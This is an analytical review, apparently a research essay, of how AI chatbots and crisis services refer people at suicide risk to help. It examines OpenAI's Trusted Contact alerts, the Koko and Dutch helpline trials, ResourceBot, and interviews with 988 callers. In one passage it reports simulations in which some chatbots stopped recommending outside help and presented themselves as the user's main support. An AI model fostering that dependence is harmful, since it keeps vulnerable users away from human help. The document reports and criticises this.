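The three models score almost the same on the single-message test but very differently on the test that uses real conversations. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the method remains useful because a company can run the same conversations through each new release. It is a limited measure of ordinary use. People who press a feedback button may be unusually pleased or angry, and the user in a recorded conversation can't respond to the new reply. Anthropic also ran its tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in the app. The company notes that the result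 measures how well Claude recovers from a bad start, not how often it replies well in live use.

Anthropic has described when its crisis banner appears, but without giving counts. Its protocol for suicide and self-harm says the banner should also appear for people seeking help for someone else and people writing fiction about suicide. This seems sensible, since a worried friend may need a helpline too, but counting banners would not show how many people are at risk. To calculate reach, Anthropic would have to separate these groups.

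Google redesigned Gemini's crisis referral in April 2026. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes how, when Gemini recognises a potential crisis, it shows an interface that lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline, or open its website, with one touch. The option then stays visible for the rest of the conversation. Google also pledged $30 million over three years to help hotlines handle more people, which addresses a later step, whether anyone answers. The one-touch design makes uptake fairly easy to count, but the announcement includes no count and no estimate of how many Gemini users are in crisis.

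### How a Trusted Contact alert works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature as an extension of the alerts that parents can receive about teenagers' accounts. The table lists the feature's steps and a measure OpenAI could report for each.

| Step | What happens | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | An adult user names one other adult in the app's settings | Share of eligible users who send an invitation, with a separate figure for those who later show signs of risk |
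| Acceptance | The contact has one week to accept | Share of invitations accepted; share of contacts still active after six months |
| Flag | An automated system detects a possible serious concern | Sensitivity and positive predictive value, based on clinicians' blind reading of flagged and unflagged conversations |
| Notice to the user | ChatGPT displays a warning that it may alert the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation | Share of users who reach out themselves; share who remove the contact or abandon the chat |
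| Human review | Trained staff decide whether the concern is serious | Time to a decision, including the slowest tenth of cases; share of flags confirmed; agreement with independent clinicians |
| Alert | The contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app | Share delivered and opened, and how quickly |
| Action | The contact checks in | Share of contacts who reach the user within a day, according to both people |

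The trigger for an alert may have narrowed since the launch. In May, OpenAI described it as talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern. OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, refers instead to suicide in both the description and the sample alert. If the detector changed with the wording, someone who injures themselves without wanting to die might no longer trigger an alert. Anyone publishing a sensitivity figure would need to specify which definition they used.

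An evaluation should also measure the effects of the warning, not just count the alerts sent, because the user sees the warning before a reviewer has read anything. A false alarm therefore reaches the user even if the reviewer later dismisses it. In a real case, the warning could help on its own if it leads the user to call the contact before the alert goes out. It could also frighten someone into closing the app.

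OpenAI says it aims to complete reviews in under an hour, but it hasn't published the actual times. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. It is unclear whether the same people review Trusted Contact cases, but the story is a reason to ask for the distribution of review times as well as the target.

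The alert gives the contact the user's name, the general reason for concern, and advice on starting a supportive conversation, but none of the chat. In the sample on its help page, OpenAI adds that its systems may have misread the situation and that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe. This design protects the user's privacy and avoids placing too much responsibility on a friend. However, the contact can't tell how urgent the situation is, and may send a casual message when a visit was needed. Interviews with contacts who had received alerts would help establish how often this happens.

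Tests of the related alerts for parents suggest that detection and speed need independent checks. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's teen mode through its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that testers received no alerts after explicitly discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then, 凤凰网 reported. Common Sense Media answered that it had kept some accounts linked for long enough, that no account had produced a timely alert, and that notifications came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

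These were test accounts, and Trusted Contact may use different thresholds. The dispute still shows why a record of fidelity matters. OpenAI could settle much of it by publishing when each test account's alerts became active, when the detector flagged a message and when a reviewer made a decision.

### NPR's search for the feature

Users need to know about Trusted Contact before they can enrol in it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked whether ChatGPT tells them about it. She used the chatbot but had never received a notice about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account on her phone and found no mention of the feature during sign-up.

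Lim had chosen to speak with ChatGPT by voice. When she asked about Trusted Contact directly, it replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it didn't confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee corrected it. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't yet available in voice conversations but that the company was working on it. In typed conversations, she said, the chatbot "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. She also said OpenAI had seen "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers.

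The test shows that a person could join and use ChatGPT four months after the feature's launch without learning of it, but one new account and a handful of colleagues are too few to establish how many users know about it. If the feature is first suggested during a crisis, it comes too late for that crisis unless the chosen contact accepts quickly, and the contact has a week to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

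"Good adoption" could refer to the number of people who opened the settings page, sent an invitation or ended up with an active contact. Even the number with an active contact would be incomplete without a figure for users at risk, who may enrol more or less often than everyone else.

### How many people the alerts could reach

A calculation with invented rates shows how much depends on enrolment. Take 1,000 ChatGPT users at serious risk and suppose that 5% have an active contact. That is 50 people. If the detector catches 80% of them, 40 remain, and if reviewers confirm 70% of those, 28 contacts receive an alert. If 60% of the contacts act, about 17 people hear from someone:

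1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 16.8

Perfect detection, perfect review and a response from every contact would raise the number only to 50, because the other 950 people have nobody for ChatGPT to alert. Perfect detection alone would raise it to 21. Raising enrolment to 20% without changing anything else would raise it to 67. If users at risk enrolled at half the assumed rate, perhaps because they feel they have nobody to name, the number would fall to about eight.

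The alerts may not help all 17 people, since some of their friends would have called that evening anyway and some calls may go badly. But the calculation also leaves out anyone who contacts a friend after seeing the warning but before reviewers reach a decision.

Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that rate held for these 1,000 users, 30 to 40 would die. If the 17 people the alerts reached were typical of the group, they would include fewer than one of those 30 to 40 on average.

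The same rates also affect staffing. If 5% of the estimated 1.2 million people a week had an active contact and the detector caught 80% of them, reviewers would receive 48,000 real cases a week. At ten minutes each, those cases would take 8,000 hours, the work of about 200 full-time reviewers, before counting false alarms or night cover. OpenAI describes the review team as small, so probably either enrolment is well below 5% or the detector flags a much narrower group than the 0.15%. If enrolment grew quickly, review times could get longer unless the company hired more staff.

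### The case for and against

Some support for the idea behind Trusted Contact comes from people who might use it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, held focus groups with people in its peer support programme, who have had suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. They wanted to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly, whom they could reach when the thoughts became overwhelming. Whiteside tried setting up the feature herself and told NPR that the steps were quite simple, but that she might have struggled to follow them if she had been very upset.

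The clinical reasoning for the alerts is that connection with other people protects against suicide. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, makes this argument in OpenAI's launch announcement and says that identifying someone ahead of time can make it easier to reach out later. The computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury also endorses the feature there. Both have ties to the project, since the association worked with OpenAI on it and De Choudhury sits on the company's expert council. Evidence that people with close relationships are at lower risk doesn't establish that an automated message to a friend lowers it, because that depends on what the friend does next.

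Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that the feature will reach those who most need it. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who has never told anyone about such thoughts may be reluctant to name someone to be alerted to them. Lockman also told NPR that a chatbot can't reproduce how a trained clinician helps a patient choose the right contact. She still sees the feature as another opportunity for human support.

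In August, NPR reported the death of a 29-year-old American woman who had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT for months without telling her parents, her best friend or her therapist. She died in February 2025, before Trusted Contact existed. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 Lifeline, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. A Trusted Contact alert might have told someone close to her that she was at risk, but she had hidden her thoughts from everyone around her, so she may not have enrolled.

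In the same report, Wilcox also says that someone who intends to die needs a person trained in assessing suicide risk who can get them into care. She was speaking of AI tools in general, but most trusted contacts won't have that training either. To meet her standard, a contact who receives an alert would have to help the user reach a professional. An evaluation could ask contacts whether this happened.

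The possibility of an alert might also make users less open. Saltz and Leibowicz say the fear of involuntary hospitalisation does this to many people. A message to a sister is much milder, but an enrolled user who doesn't want her to worry still has a reason to keep quiet. The detector would then have less to find, and the user would lose a place where they spoke freely. OpenAI could check whether users' disclosures fall after they enrol, relative to those of similar users who never enrolled. The effect matters most among people who had previously disclosed risk, who may be only a small fraction of those enrolled.

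### Complaints that prompts make distress worse

In an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, one user complained that automatic suicide hotline messages increased their distress and anger. The user wrote that the messages appeared when the conversation was plainly autobiographical and contained no request for help, and that each interruption caused more frustration. They asked for gentler replies, a way to report mistakes and an option to turn the prompts off.

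One complaint can't show how common the reaction is, and people who found a prompt useful have little reason to post about it. Still, it is plausible that repeated prompts anger people. If they do, the chatbots that persisted most in the simulations by Nepal and colleagues could be doing the most harm while scoring well on a test that counts referrals.

The hypothesis covers two problems. Prompts might annoy people who were never at risk, in which case a more precise detector would help. They might also upset people who are at risk, for instance because a phone number feels like a dismissal. A better detector would then make matters worse by showing the same message to more of them, and the company would need to change the message. Researchers could use Claude's banner to study the first group separately, because it appears by design to people writing fiction about suicide.

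A company could test for harm by comparing conversations that scored just above the detector's threshold, where the prompt appeared, with those just below it, where it didn't. Users in the two groups should be otherwise similar, though a randomised comparison would give stronger evidence. Conversation length is hard to interpret as an outcome, because someone who closes the app after seeing a hotline number may be angry or may be calling it. The company would learn more by asking users the next day whether the message helped and recording whether they confided in the chatbot again.

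## The Koko trial and later tests of prompts to use crisis lines

In 2017 the peer-support app Koko tested a short prompt meant to make users more likely to act on a referral to a crisis service, and asked them some hours later whether they had used one. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock reported in 2019 that the prompt increased use (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*). Later tests of the same idea have been less encouraging, partly because they measured different things.

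### Asking what gets in the way

Koko's prompt is a barrier reduction intervention, which asks why someone would not use a crisis line and then addresses their reasons. Koko's anonymous users, mostly teenagers and young adults, posted about stressful situations and helped one another see them differently. When the system classified a post as a crisis, a bot showed the user a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem.

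The bot then asked users in the intervention group how likely they were to try those services. Those who answered "very likely" carried on using the app. The others saw a menu of five common concerns and could tap any of them to read a two- or three-sentence reply. For example, a user who worried that a call would bring the police could read that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

To write the menu, the researchers asked thousands of users why they had ignored earlier referrals, and coded a random sample of 245 answers. One of the most common reasons, at 13%, was that the user wasn't really in danger and could handle things alone. The researchers left this reason off the menu because they couldn't know whether the user was mistaken, and contradicting them might feel dismissive. The method is designed to correct misconceptions, so it offers no good way to address a concern that may be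 true.

### From 39,450 users to 652 answers

| Stage | Users |
|---|---|
| Signed up between 10 August and 20 September 2017, and randomised | 39,450 |
| Posted on the network | 29,304 |
| Wrote a post that the system classified as a crisis | 1,580 (775 with the prompt, 805 without) |
| Answered the follow-up question | 652 (325 with the prompt, 327 without) |

Koko randomised people at sign-up because its existing software for testing features, such as colour schemes, worked that way. This doesn't bias the comparison, since the two groups had the same experience until the system flagged a post. But only the 1,580 people whose posts were flagged count towards the trial's effective sample size.

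A crisis meant a possible risk of serious, imminent physical harm from the user or someone else. When the bot asked, 1,036 of the 1,580 confirmed they were in crisis, most often because of suicidal ideation (52.6%) or self-injury (21.1%). Another 281 said the system had misread their post, and 264 said they were writing about another person. The researchers kept all of them in the trial, reasoning that someone who fears the police has a motive to deny being in crisis.

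At follow-up, 40.7% of those who had reported a misreading said they had used a crisis service, about the same rate as everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the reports of a misreading were untrue. It could also mean that some users said they had used a crisis service when they had not.

### What the prompt added

Both groups saw the list of crisis services, so the trial measures what the prompt added to the referral but can't show whether the referral itself helped.

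Five hours after showing the list, the bot invited users to answer questions, including "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" The median user started answering about 11 hours after seeing the list. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Analysis | Used a service, with the prompt | Used a service, without it | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
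| People who answered (652) | 48.9% (159 of 325) | 39.8% (130 of 327) | 9.1 points | 1.23 |
| Everyone flagged, by intention to treat (1,580) | 20.5% (159 of 775) | 16.1% (130 of 805) | 4.4 points | 1.27 (the paper prints 1.20) |

The risk ratio is the share in one group divided by the share in the other. The paper reports a ratio of 1.20 for the intention-to-treat analysis, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.42, but 20.5 divided by 16.1 is 1.27. The reported ratio is probably wrong, because the percentages match the paper's estimate that 23 people would have to receive the prompt for one more to use a service. Recalculating from the counts gives an interval of about 1.03 to 1.57, so the result is still statistically significant, though the true effect could be close to zero.

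How much the prompt could do for everyone in crisis also depends on detection. As an illustration, take 100 crisis posts, each by a different person. Koko's classifiers had a sensitivity of 0.64, so they would flag 64. With the intention-to-treat difference of 4.4 points, the prompt would add about three users of crisis services:

100 × 0.64 × 0.044 ≈ 2.8

Using the difference among people who answered would give about six instead. Perfect detection would raise the lower estimate only to 4.4, so a more persuasive prompt could help more than a better classifier. The calculation assumes that the prompt works as well in real crises as it did among everyone flagged. It may also understate detection, because the 0.64 covers only the classifiers, and human moderators reviewed the posts the classifiers were unsure about.

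Three in 100 is a small gain, but an automated message costs almost nothing to send. If the effect is real, the message could be worth sending on a service with millions of users.

### Self-report and the missing 59%

Of the 1,580 people in the trial, 928 (59%) did not answer the follow-up. The intention-to-treat analysis counts all of them as not having used a service, which is surely wrong for some. The estimate still depends on the people who answered, even though counting the rest as non-users might seem cautious.

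The result could disappear if the people who didn't answer differed between the groups. Suppose 40% of the non-responders in the control group had used a service, the same rate as among those who answered. If 33% of the non-responders who got the prompt had done so, the two full groups would have used services equally often. This could happen if people who had followed the bot's advice were more willing to report back to it.

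Jaroszewski and colleagues found no significant difference at the start between people who answered and people who didn't, although those who didn't were slightly more likely to be at high risk (50.6% against 45.8%). They also estimated the missing answers statistically and got nearly identical results. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but Koko didn't record age, gender or location, so the estimates couldn't adjust for them.

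The trial also relied on self-report, which would be a problem even if everyone had responded. The same bot that urged people to use a service later asked whether they had, and it had urged the intervention group harder. If about nine in every 100 people in that group said yes just to please it, they would account for the whole difference among those who answered. People could also count opening a web page as having "tried" a service. For over two fifths of the people who reported using a service, the researchers didn't know which one.

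It is also unclear which part of the prompt worked. Only the intervention group was asked how likely they were to use the services, and being asked may have made some people take the idea more seriously, whatever they read afterwards. In exploratory analyses, neither the kind nor the number of concerns people looked up made a difference to their use of services. If the replies themselves increased use, one might expect some difference there, though the subgroups were small.

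Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko, which gave him an interest in the result. An independent replication would therefore be especially useful.

### The Dutch helpline trial

The closest thing to a replication comes from 113 Suicide Prevention, which runs the Dutch national helpline. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 70% score above the threshold for severe ideation, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

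*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 1,222 people in late 2022. All had severe scores, and none had already said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The intervention group then read a message written for that reason, with quotes from counsellors and from a person who had sought help, while the control group read the site's general advice. Everyone could then press a button to exit or one that led to the helpline.

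Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 9 percentage points lower in the intervention group to 4 points higher. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a benefit of 9 points, the difference among Koko's responders, but it doesn't rule out a benefit of around 4 points.

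The message did increase how likely people said they were to contact the helpline. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose from 2.41 to 2.78 in the intervention group and from 2.40 to 2.55 in the control group. After adjustment for other characteristics, the difference between the groups was 0.22 points. People who got the tailored message were also slightly more satisfied with the test.

The Dutch control group received much more than Koko's did. It answered both the question about likelihood and the question about reasons, so the Dutch trial tested only the tailored text, whereas Koko tested the questions and the text together. The Dutch result is what we would expect if the questions produced most of Koko's effect, but nobody has tested this directly. Jaroszewski and colleagues recommended that future studies ask everyone how likely they are to use the services, which would separate the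 effect of the questions from that of the text.

About a third of both groups pressed the helpline button, whereas fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers reach the contact page. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because people who volunteer for a study may be more willing to seek help. But the trial had excluded the most willing, and the gap is large. Making people choose between "exit" and "helpline" may increase helpline use more than any wording of the advice before it, and this would be easy to test.

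In the Dutch trial, 39.5% of the intervention group and 34.2% of the control group also dropped out before the end. Van der Burgt and colleagues got the same main result when they filled in the missing data with statistical estimates.

### ResourceBot

*Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, 2024) adapted Koko's prompt for people researchers were following over time. The study recruited 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, ResourceBot checked that they were in distress, offered crisis services, asked what might stop them from using one, and responded to the answer. It did this at most once a day.

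ResourceBot was sent 221 times, to 36 people. They opened and submitted it 192 times, an engagement rate of 87%. In the 165 follow-up surveys completed an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service.

The 87% overstates how much attention people gave the prompt. They skipped the opening question in 56 of the 192 cases, and they reached the question about how likely they were to use the services in only 100. They answered "very likely" six times. The study also paid participants to fill in surveys in the same app, which may have encouraged them to open one more.

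Even with a result of zero, the true share of people who would use a service could be as high as 8%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, because the 165 answers came from at most 35 people. An hour is also a short time, and Koko's users typically answered after 11 hours. In a separate daily survey, three participants each reported using some crisis resource on one day of the study, and one of them had called a crisis line. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether ResourceBot raised or lowered use.

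The participants' history may explain the result better than the tool's design does. At the start, 49 of the 74 said that crisis lines wouldn't help them. Twenty-five had called one before, and on average they rated its helpfulness 1.12 out of 5. Correcting misconceptions about crisis lines does little for someone who has already called one and found it unhelpful.

### Trials on social media

*Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial, run within social media, of a single-session intervention, a programme completed in one sitting. Many platforms automatically show a hotline number when a young person searches for or posts a word such as "suicide". Cohen and colleagues noted that little research had examined whether young people then use the hotline, or whether another way of offering help would do more for hope and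 help-seeking. Morris also co-authored this trial.

Coppersmith says that a trial similar to Koko's, presumably this one, found that a brief automated intervention could increase the reported use of crisis resources. If so, the trial supports the Koko result but has the same main weakness, because it relies on what people say they did.

Harvard researchers, including Matthew Nock of the Koko trial, also planned a test on RallyPoint, a social network for American servicemembers and veterans. An algorithm would flag worrying posts, and the people who wrote them would get either the barrier reduction intervention or the usual response. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* lists the trial as terminated with 29 participants. Harvard University, the sponsor, gave slow recruitment as the reason. Koko found 1,580 eligible people in six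 weeks because it ran its trial inside its own product, under terms of use that users had accepted, an arrangement that raises questions about consent.

### Why people do not call

The three tests offered people different lists of reasons, so the percentages in the table aren't directly comparable. Koko and ResourceBot also let people choose more than one reason.

| Test | Who answered | Most common reasons |
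|---|---|---|
| Koko | Users who said they were unlikely to use the services | Just want to chat, 53%; don't want the police called, 43%; thoughts too intense, 31%; don't trust professionals, 20%; no phone, 14% |
| 113 | The 772 people who finished the trial | Problems not serious enough, 27%; 113 can't help, 21%; scared to talk about feelings, 19%; would rather solve it alone, 12%; scared that people will find out, 11% |
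| ResourceBot | Participants who hadn't used a service, over 165 follow-up surveys | Didn't think it would help, 46%; handled it alone, 42%; too much time or effort, 20%; felt better without it, 15% |

A chatbot can address the fear of a police visit with factual information, but most of the other reasons people give for not contacting a crisis line are harder to address. When someone says their problems aren't serious enough, that may be a symptom of their illness or a fair judgement, and a chatbot can't reliably tell which. Someone who says a crisis line won't help may be speaking from experience.

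Some of the reasons are about the phone call itself, so a different service might overcome them. ResourceBot's users made 81 requests for services they could text and 19 for services they could call. Among Koko users who got the prompt, 18.5% reported using Crisis Text Line and 5.2% reported using a suicide hotline. A chatbot that offers only a phone number may therefore discourage people needlessly, since its users have already chosen to type.

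"I just want to chat" matters more for a chatbot than it did for Koko, because a chatbot can satisfy that wish by itself. In simulations by Nepal and colleagues, chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). This gives a user who wants company even less reason to contact anyone else. The conversation is also a good opportunity to ask what is keeping the user from seeking outside help, but those chatbots hardly ever asked.

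In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had sought emotional support from AI and had recently been concerned about their mental health. Most of them were already in clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people, and barriers to getting care mattered less. None of the three menus included this concern. A prompt could include the fact that crisis counsellors have chosen this work, but nobody has tested whether that persuades anyone.

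The more severe the participants' problems were, the less they wanted the AI to escalate a crisis, which fits the pattern of help negation. The study surveyed preferences, so it can't show how people would react to a particular prompt when they saw it. But it suggests that a prompt that does well among all users could do worse among those at greatest risk. Jaroszewski and colleagues found no sign that the Koko prompt worked differently for people with suicidal ideation or a past attempt, though the trial was too small to be conclusive.

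Repeating a referral may not help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to conversational AI in a mental health crisis, describes a respondent who grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". This person went to sleep without calling. Overall, 16% of respondents went to sleep after their conversations. The study treats sleep as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, though a less desirable outcome than a positive step toward help.

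### Clicks, intentions and actual use

These tests used four proxy outcomes: engagement with the prompt, clicks on a link, stated intentions and reported use. The results show that one can change while another stays the same, so a company that picks the easiest one to count could reach the wrong conclusion.

Engagement is the weakest of the four measures. ResourceBot had an 87% engagement rate but no reported resource use in the following hour. Its participants also selected a service 199 times from a permanent list of crisis services in the app. Over the same two weeks, the daily surveys recorded only three uses of any crisis resource. The surveys had gaps, and some people may have opened the list out of curiosity when they joined the study. Even so, a company that reported 199 views of crisis resources would give a very misleading impression of how many people got help.

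A click is at least an action, and software can record it for everyone who stays on the page. However, the Dutch helpline is anonymous, so Van der Burgt and colleagues couldn't tell how many people who pressed the button then spoke to a counsellor. They also couldn't count people who pressed "exit" and called the next day. The button measured willingness to contact the helpline at one moment, a few minutes after a test that may have been upsetting.

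Among people in Koko's intervention group who answered the follow-up, 69.0% of those who had said they were "very likely" to use a service reported doing so, compared with 43.3% of those who had said "not likely". Stated intention therefore predicts use to some extent. But far more people had answered "not likely", so they made up about 110 of the 159 who reported using a service. A company that treated that answer as a refusal would have been wrong about more than two thirds of the eventual users. Some of them may have changed their minds because of the prompt, since only people who answered "not likely" went on to see the menu.

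In the Dutch trial, stated likelihood rose but clicks on the helpline button did not. These two findings are compatible. People who started one point higher on the likelihood scale had 23% higher odds of pressing the button. If raising someone's score had the same effect as starting with a higher one, the gain of 0.22 points would raise the odds by about 5%, increasing the share who press the button from 35.7% to about 36.7%. The trial was far too small to detect a change of one percentage point.

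Even that small gain depends on the assumption that changing a proxy also changes the real outcome, which is often false. People who say they are likely to call may differ in many ways from those who don't, such as how much they trust strangers. A message that raises the score without changing those things might produce no extra calls. An evaluation therefore has to show that changing the proxy changes the outcome, not only that the two are correlated.

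Of the four measures, reported use is the closest to what matters, but it has the most missing data and depends on people's honesty. The most direct improvement would be for a crisis service to count contacts from each group without identifying them, perhaps by giving each group its own link or text keyword. Jaroszewski and colleagues also recommended objective tracking in future studies.

Counting only crisis-line contacts would still miss much of the help people seek. According to *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults*, 72.6% of adults who had been in a mental health crisis in the past year sought help. Of those, 17.5% contacted 988, while 53.2% turned to a health care provider and 39.8% to family or friends. A prompt that led someone to turn to a family member would count as a failure in all three tests, while one that led someone to text a crisis line instead of calling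 their psychiatrist would count as a success, whether or not the change was good for them.

A trial can avoid the separate question of whether crisis calls help by measuring people's condition later. The French trial ORIAS is doing this. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève and Manon, 2026) describes a plan to randomise 386 people aged 18 to 25 who write to a suicide prevention team on Facebook Messenger. Half get a list of mental health resources. The others get online support from a nurse or psychologist, who assesses their risk and gradually guides them toward care. The main outcome is the intensity of suicidal ideation three months later, and the researchers will also record suicide attempts and use of health services.

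ORIAS began collecting data in October 2022 and had recruited 375 people by December 2025, with first results due in early 2027. It should show how much better or worse young people do with a clinician than with a list of resources, which is roughly what most chatbots offer now. It won't show how to persuade people to ask for help, because everyone in the study already has.

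## What callers to the 988 Lifeline report afterwards

A referral can help only if the service it leads to helps. In the United States that service is usually the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local crisis centres that answer calls, texts and online chats. SAMHSA, the federal agency for mental health and substance use, funds the network, and Vibrant Emotional Health runs it. The Lifeline switched from a ten-digit number to 988 in July 2022. Monthly contacts have more than doubled since then and often approach or exceed 700,000, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). About 68% of contacts in the 2025 fiscal year were phone calls, according to *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026), a briefing from GAO, the US government's audit office.

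A call normally goes to a centre near the caller, and a national backup centre takes it if nobody local answers. In May 2026, the share of calls answered in the caller's own state ranged from 62% in the District of Columbia to 99% in Mississippi and Rhode Island. More callers get through than these figures suggest, because backup counsellors also answer calls, though they may know less about local services.

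### Interviews with 437 callers

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, asked suicidal adults how their calls had gone. The adults had each called one of 12 centres between April 2020 and August 2021. The researchers chose these centres to represent the network by region and size. The calls took place before the Lifeline's number changed to 988, but the researchers argue that the results still apply because the centres and their guidance for counsellors are largely the same.

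| Stage | Callers |
|---|---|
| A counsellor asked permission for the researchers to get in touch | 1,169 |
| Agreed | 900 |
| Randomly selected for an interview | 642 |
| Remained after the researchers excluded ineligible callers | 620 |
| Completed the interview | 437 |

At the end of the call, counsellors asked callers to take part in a follow-up interview, but did not ask anyone who needed emergency services. Interviewers from outside the centres phoned an average of 13 days later. Many of the callers had been at serious risk. Just over half had attempted suicide before the call, and a similar share said they had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts.

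| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How much did the call help you? | A lot, 71.7%; a little, 26.0%; neither helped nor hurt, 1.6%; made things a little worse, 0.7% |
| To what extent did the call stop you from killing yourself? | A lot, 69.6%; a little, 18.5%; not at all, 1.6%; was not at risk of acting, 10.1% |
| Have you had any thoughts of killing yourself since the call? | Yes, 40.8%; no, 59.2% |

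The second question produced the study's best-known result, that 88.1% of callers said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. This can't mean that 88% would otherwise have died, since Litman's estimate for people at high risk was only 3% or 4%. The callers' other answers also suggest that many didn't take the question literally. When the interviewers asked how likely they had been to act on their thoughts, 111 said "not at all likely". In the whole study, 51 people said that the call hadn't stopped them or that they hadn't been at risk of acting, and three gave no answer. At least 57 of the 111 must therefore have said that the call stopped them. The question probably measures relief and gratitude as well as danger averted.

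Suicidal thoughts returned in about 41% of callers, close to the 43% in a 2007 study by some of the same researchers. A single conversation can get someone through a night without ending a long illness, so the return of these thoughts doesn't mean that the call failed. They returned in 51.6% of callers who had been extremely likely to act on them, compared with 27.9% of those who had been not at all likely.

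### Which counsellor practices went with better results

Callers also rated how far their counsellor had done 12 things, which the researchers grouped into three scales. The table gives odds ratios for a one-step increase on each scale. The odds ratios in the last two rows compare callers who got a plan or referral with those who didn't. Figures above 1 in the first two columns and below 1 in the third are favourable.

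| Practice | Call helped a lot, not a little | Call stopped them a lot, not a little | Suicidal thoughts since the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, such as listening and empathy | 2.09 | 1.64 | 0.76 |
| Solving problems together | 1.73 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| Assessing and managing safety | 1.55 | 1.45 | 0.87 |
| Plan for a future crisis | 2.28 | 1.79 | 0.86 (not significant) |
| Referral to mental health services | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.08 (not significant) | 0.90 (not significant) |

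The last row shows that callers who received a referral, about half of the total, reported much the same results as the others. This is a concern for any product that mainly gives referrals. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate benefit, and a counsellor's referral to a clinic differs from a chatbot's referral to a counsellor. Still, the callers' reports give more evidence that a good conversation and a safety plan help than that a referral does.

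Even that support is limited, because the same person rated the counsellor and the outcome in the same interview. Someone who felt better two weeks later may have remembered the counsellor more favourably. Gould and colleagues point out that callers who rated their counsellors highly also had fewer recurrent suicidal thoughts, which is a more specific outcome than helpfulness. But a person whose suicidal thoughts had returned might also remember the call less favourably.

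### No comparison group, and many missing callers

People tend to call a crisis line at their worst moment, so many would feel better two weeks later through regression to the mean alone. The study had no comparison group, so its results can't separate this improvement from the effect of the call. They also can't show whether the share of callers with recurrent thoughts would have been higher than 41% without the call.

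A second problem is that follow-up is voluntary. Of the callers counsellors approached, 77% agreed to be contacted, and about 70% of the eligible callers selected completed an interview, so the results represent roughly 54% of those approached. In the worst case, if everyone else had said the call didn't help, the share who said it helped would fall from 98% to 53%. The missing callers may well differ from the rest. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, a Chinese hotline study, followed 2,000 people for a year and lost touch with 17.2% of them. The people it lost touch with were more likely to have reported high suicidal intent at the start of their call. Of the rest, 16.8% had a suicidal act within the year, so persistent researchers can track attempts after a call.

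The 98% also applies only to adults who phoned. In an earlier evaluation of the Lifeline's online chat, which Gould and colleagues cite, about two thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful and nearly half were less suicidal by the end. People may answer an automated survey more harshly than they would a friendly interviewer, so the gap may not reflect the quality of the service. But people already typing to a chatbot may well prefer to text or chat, and the lower figure is more relevant to them.

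### Whether 988 has reduced suicide deaths

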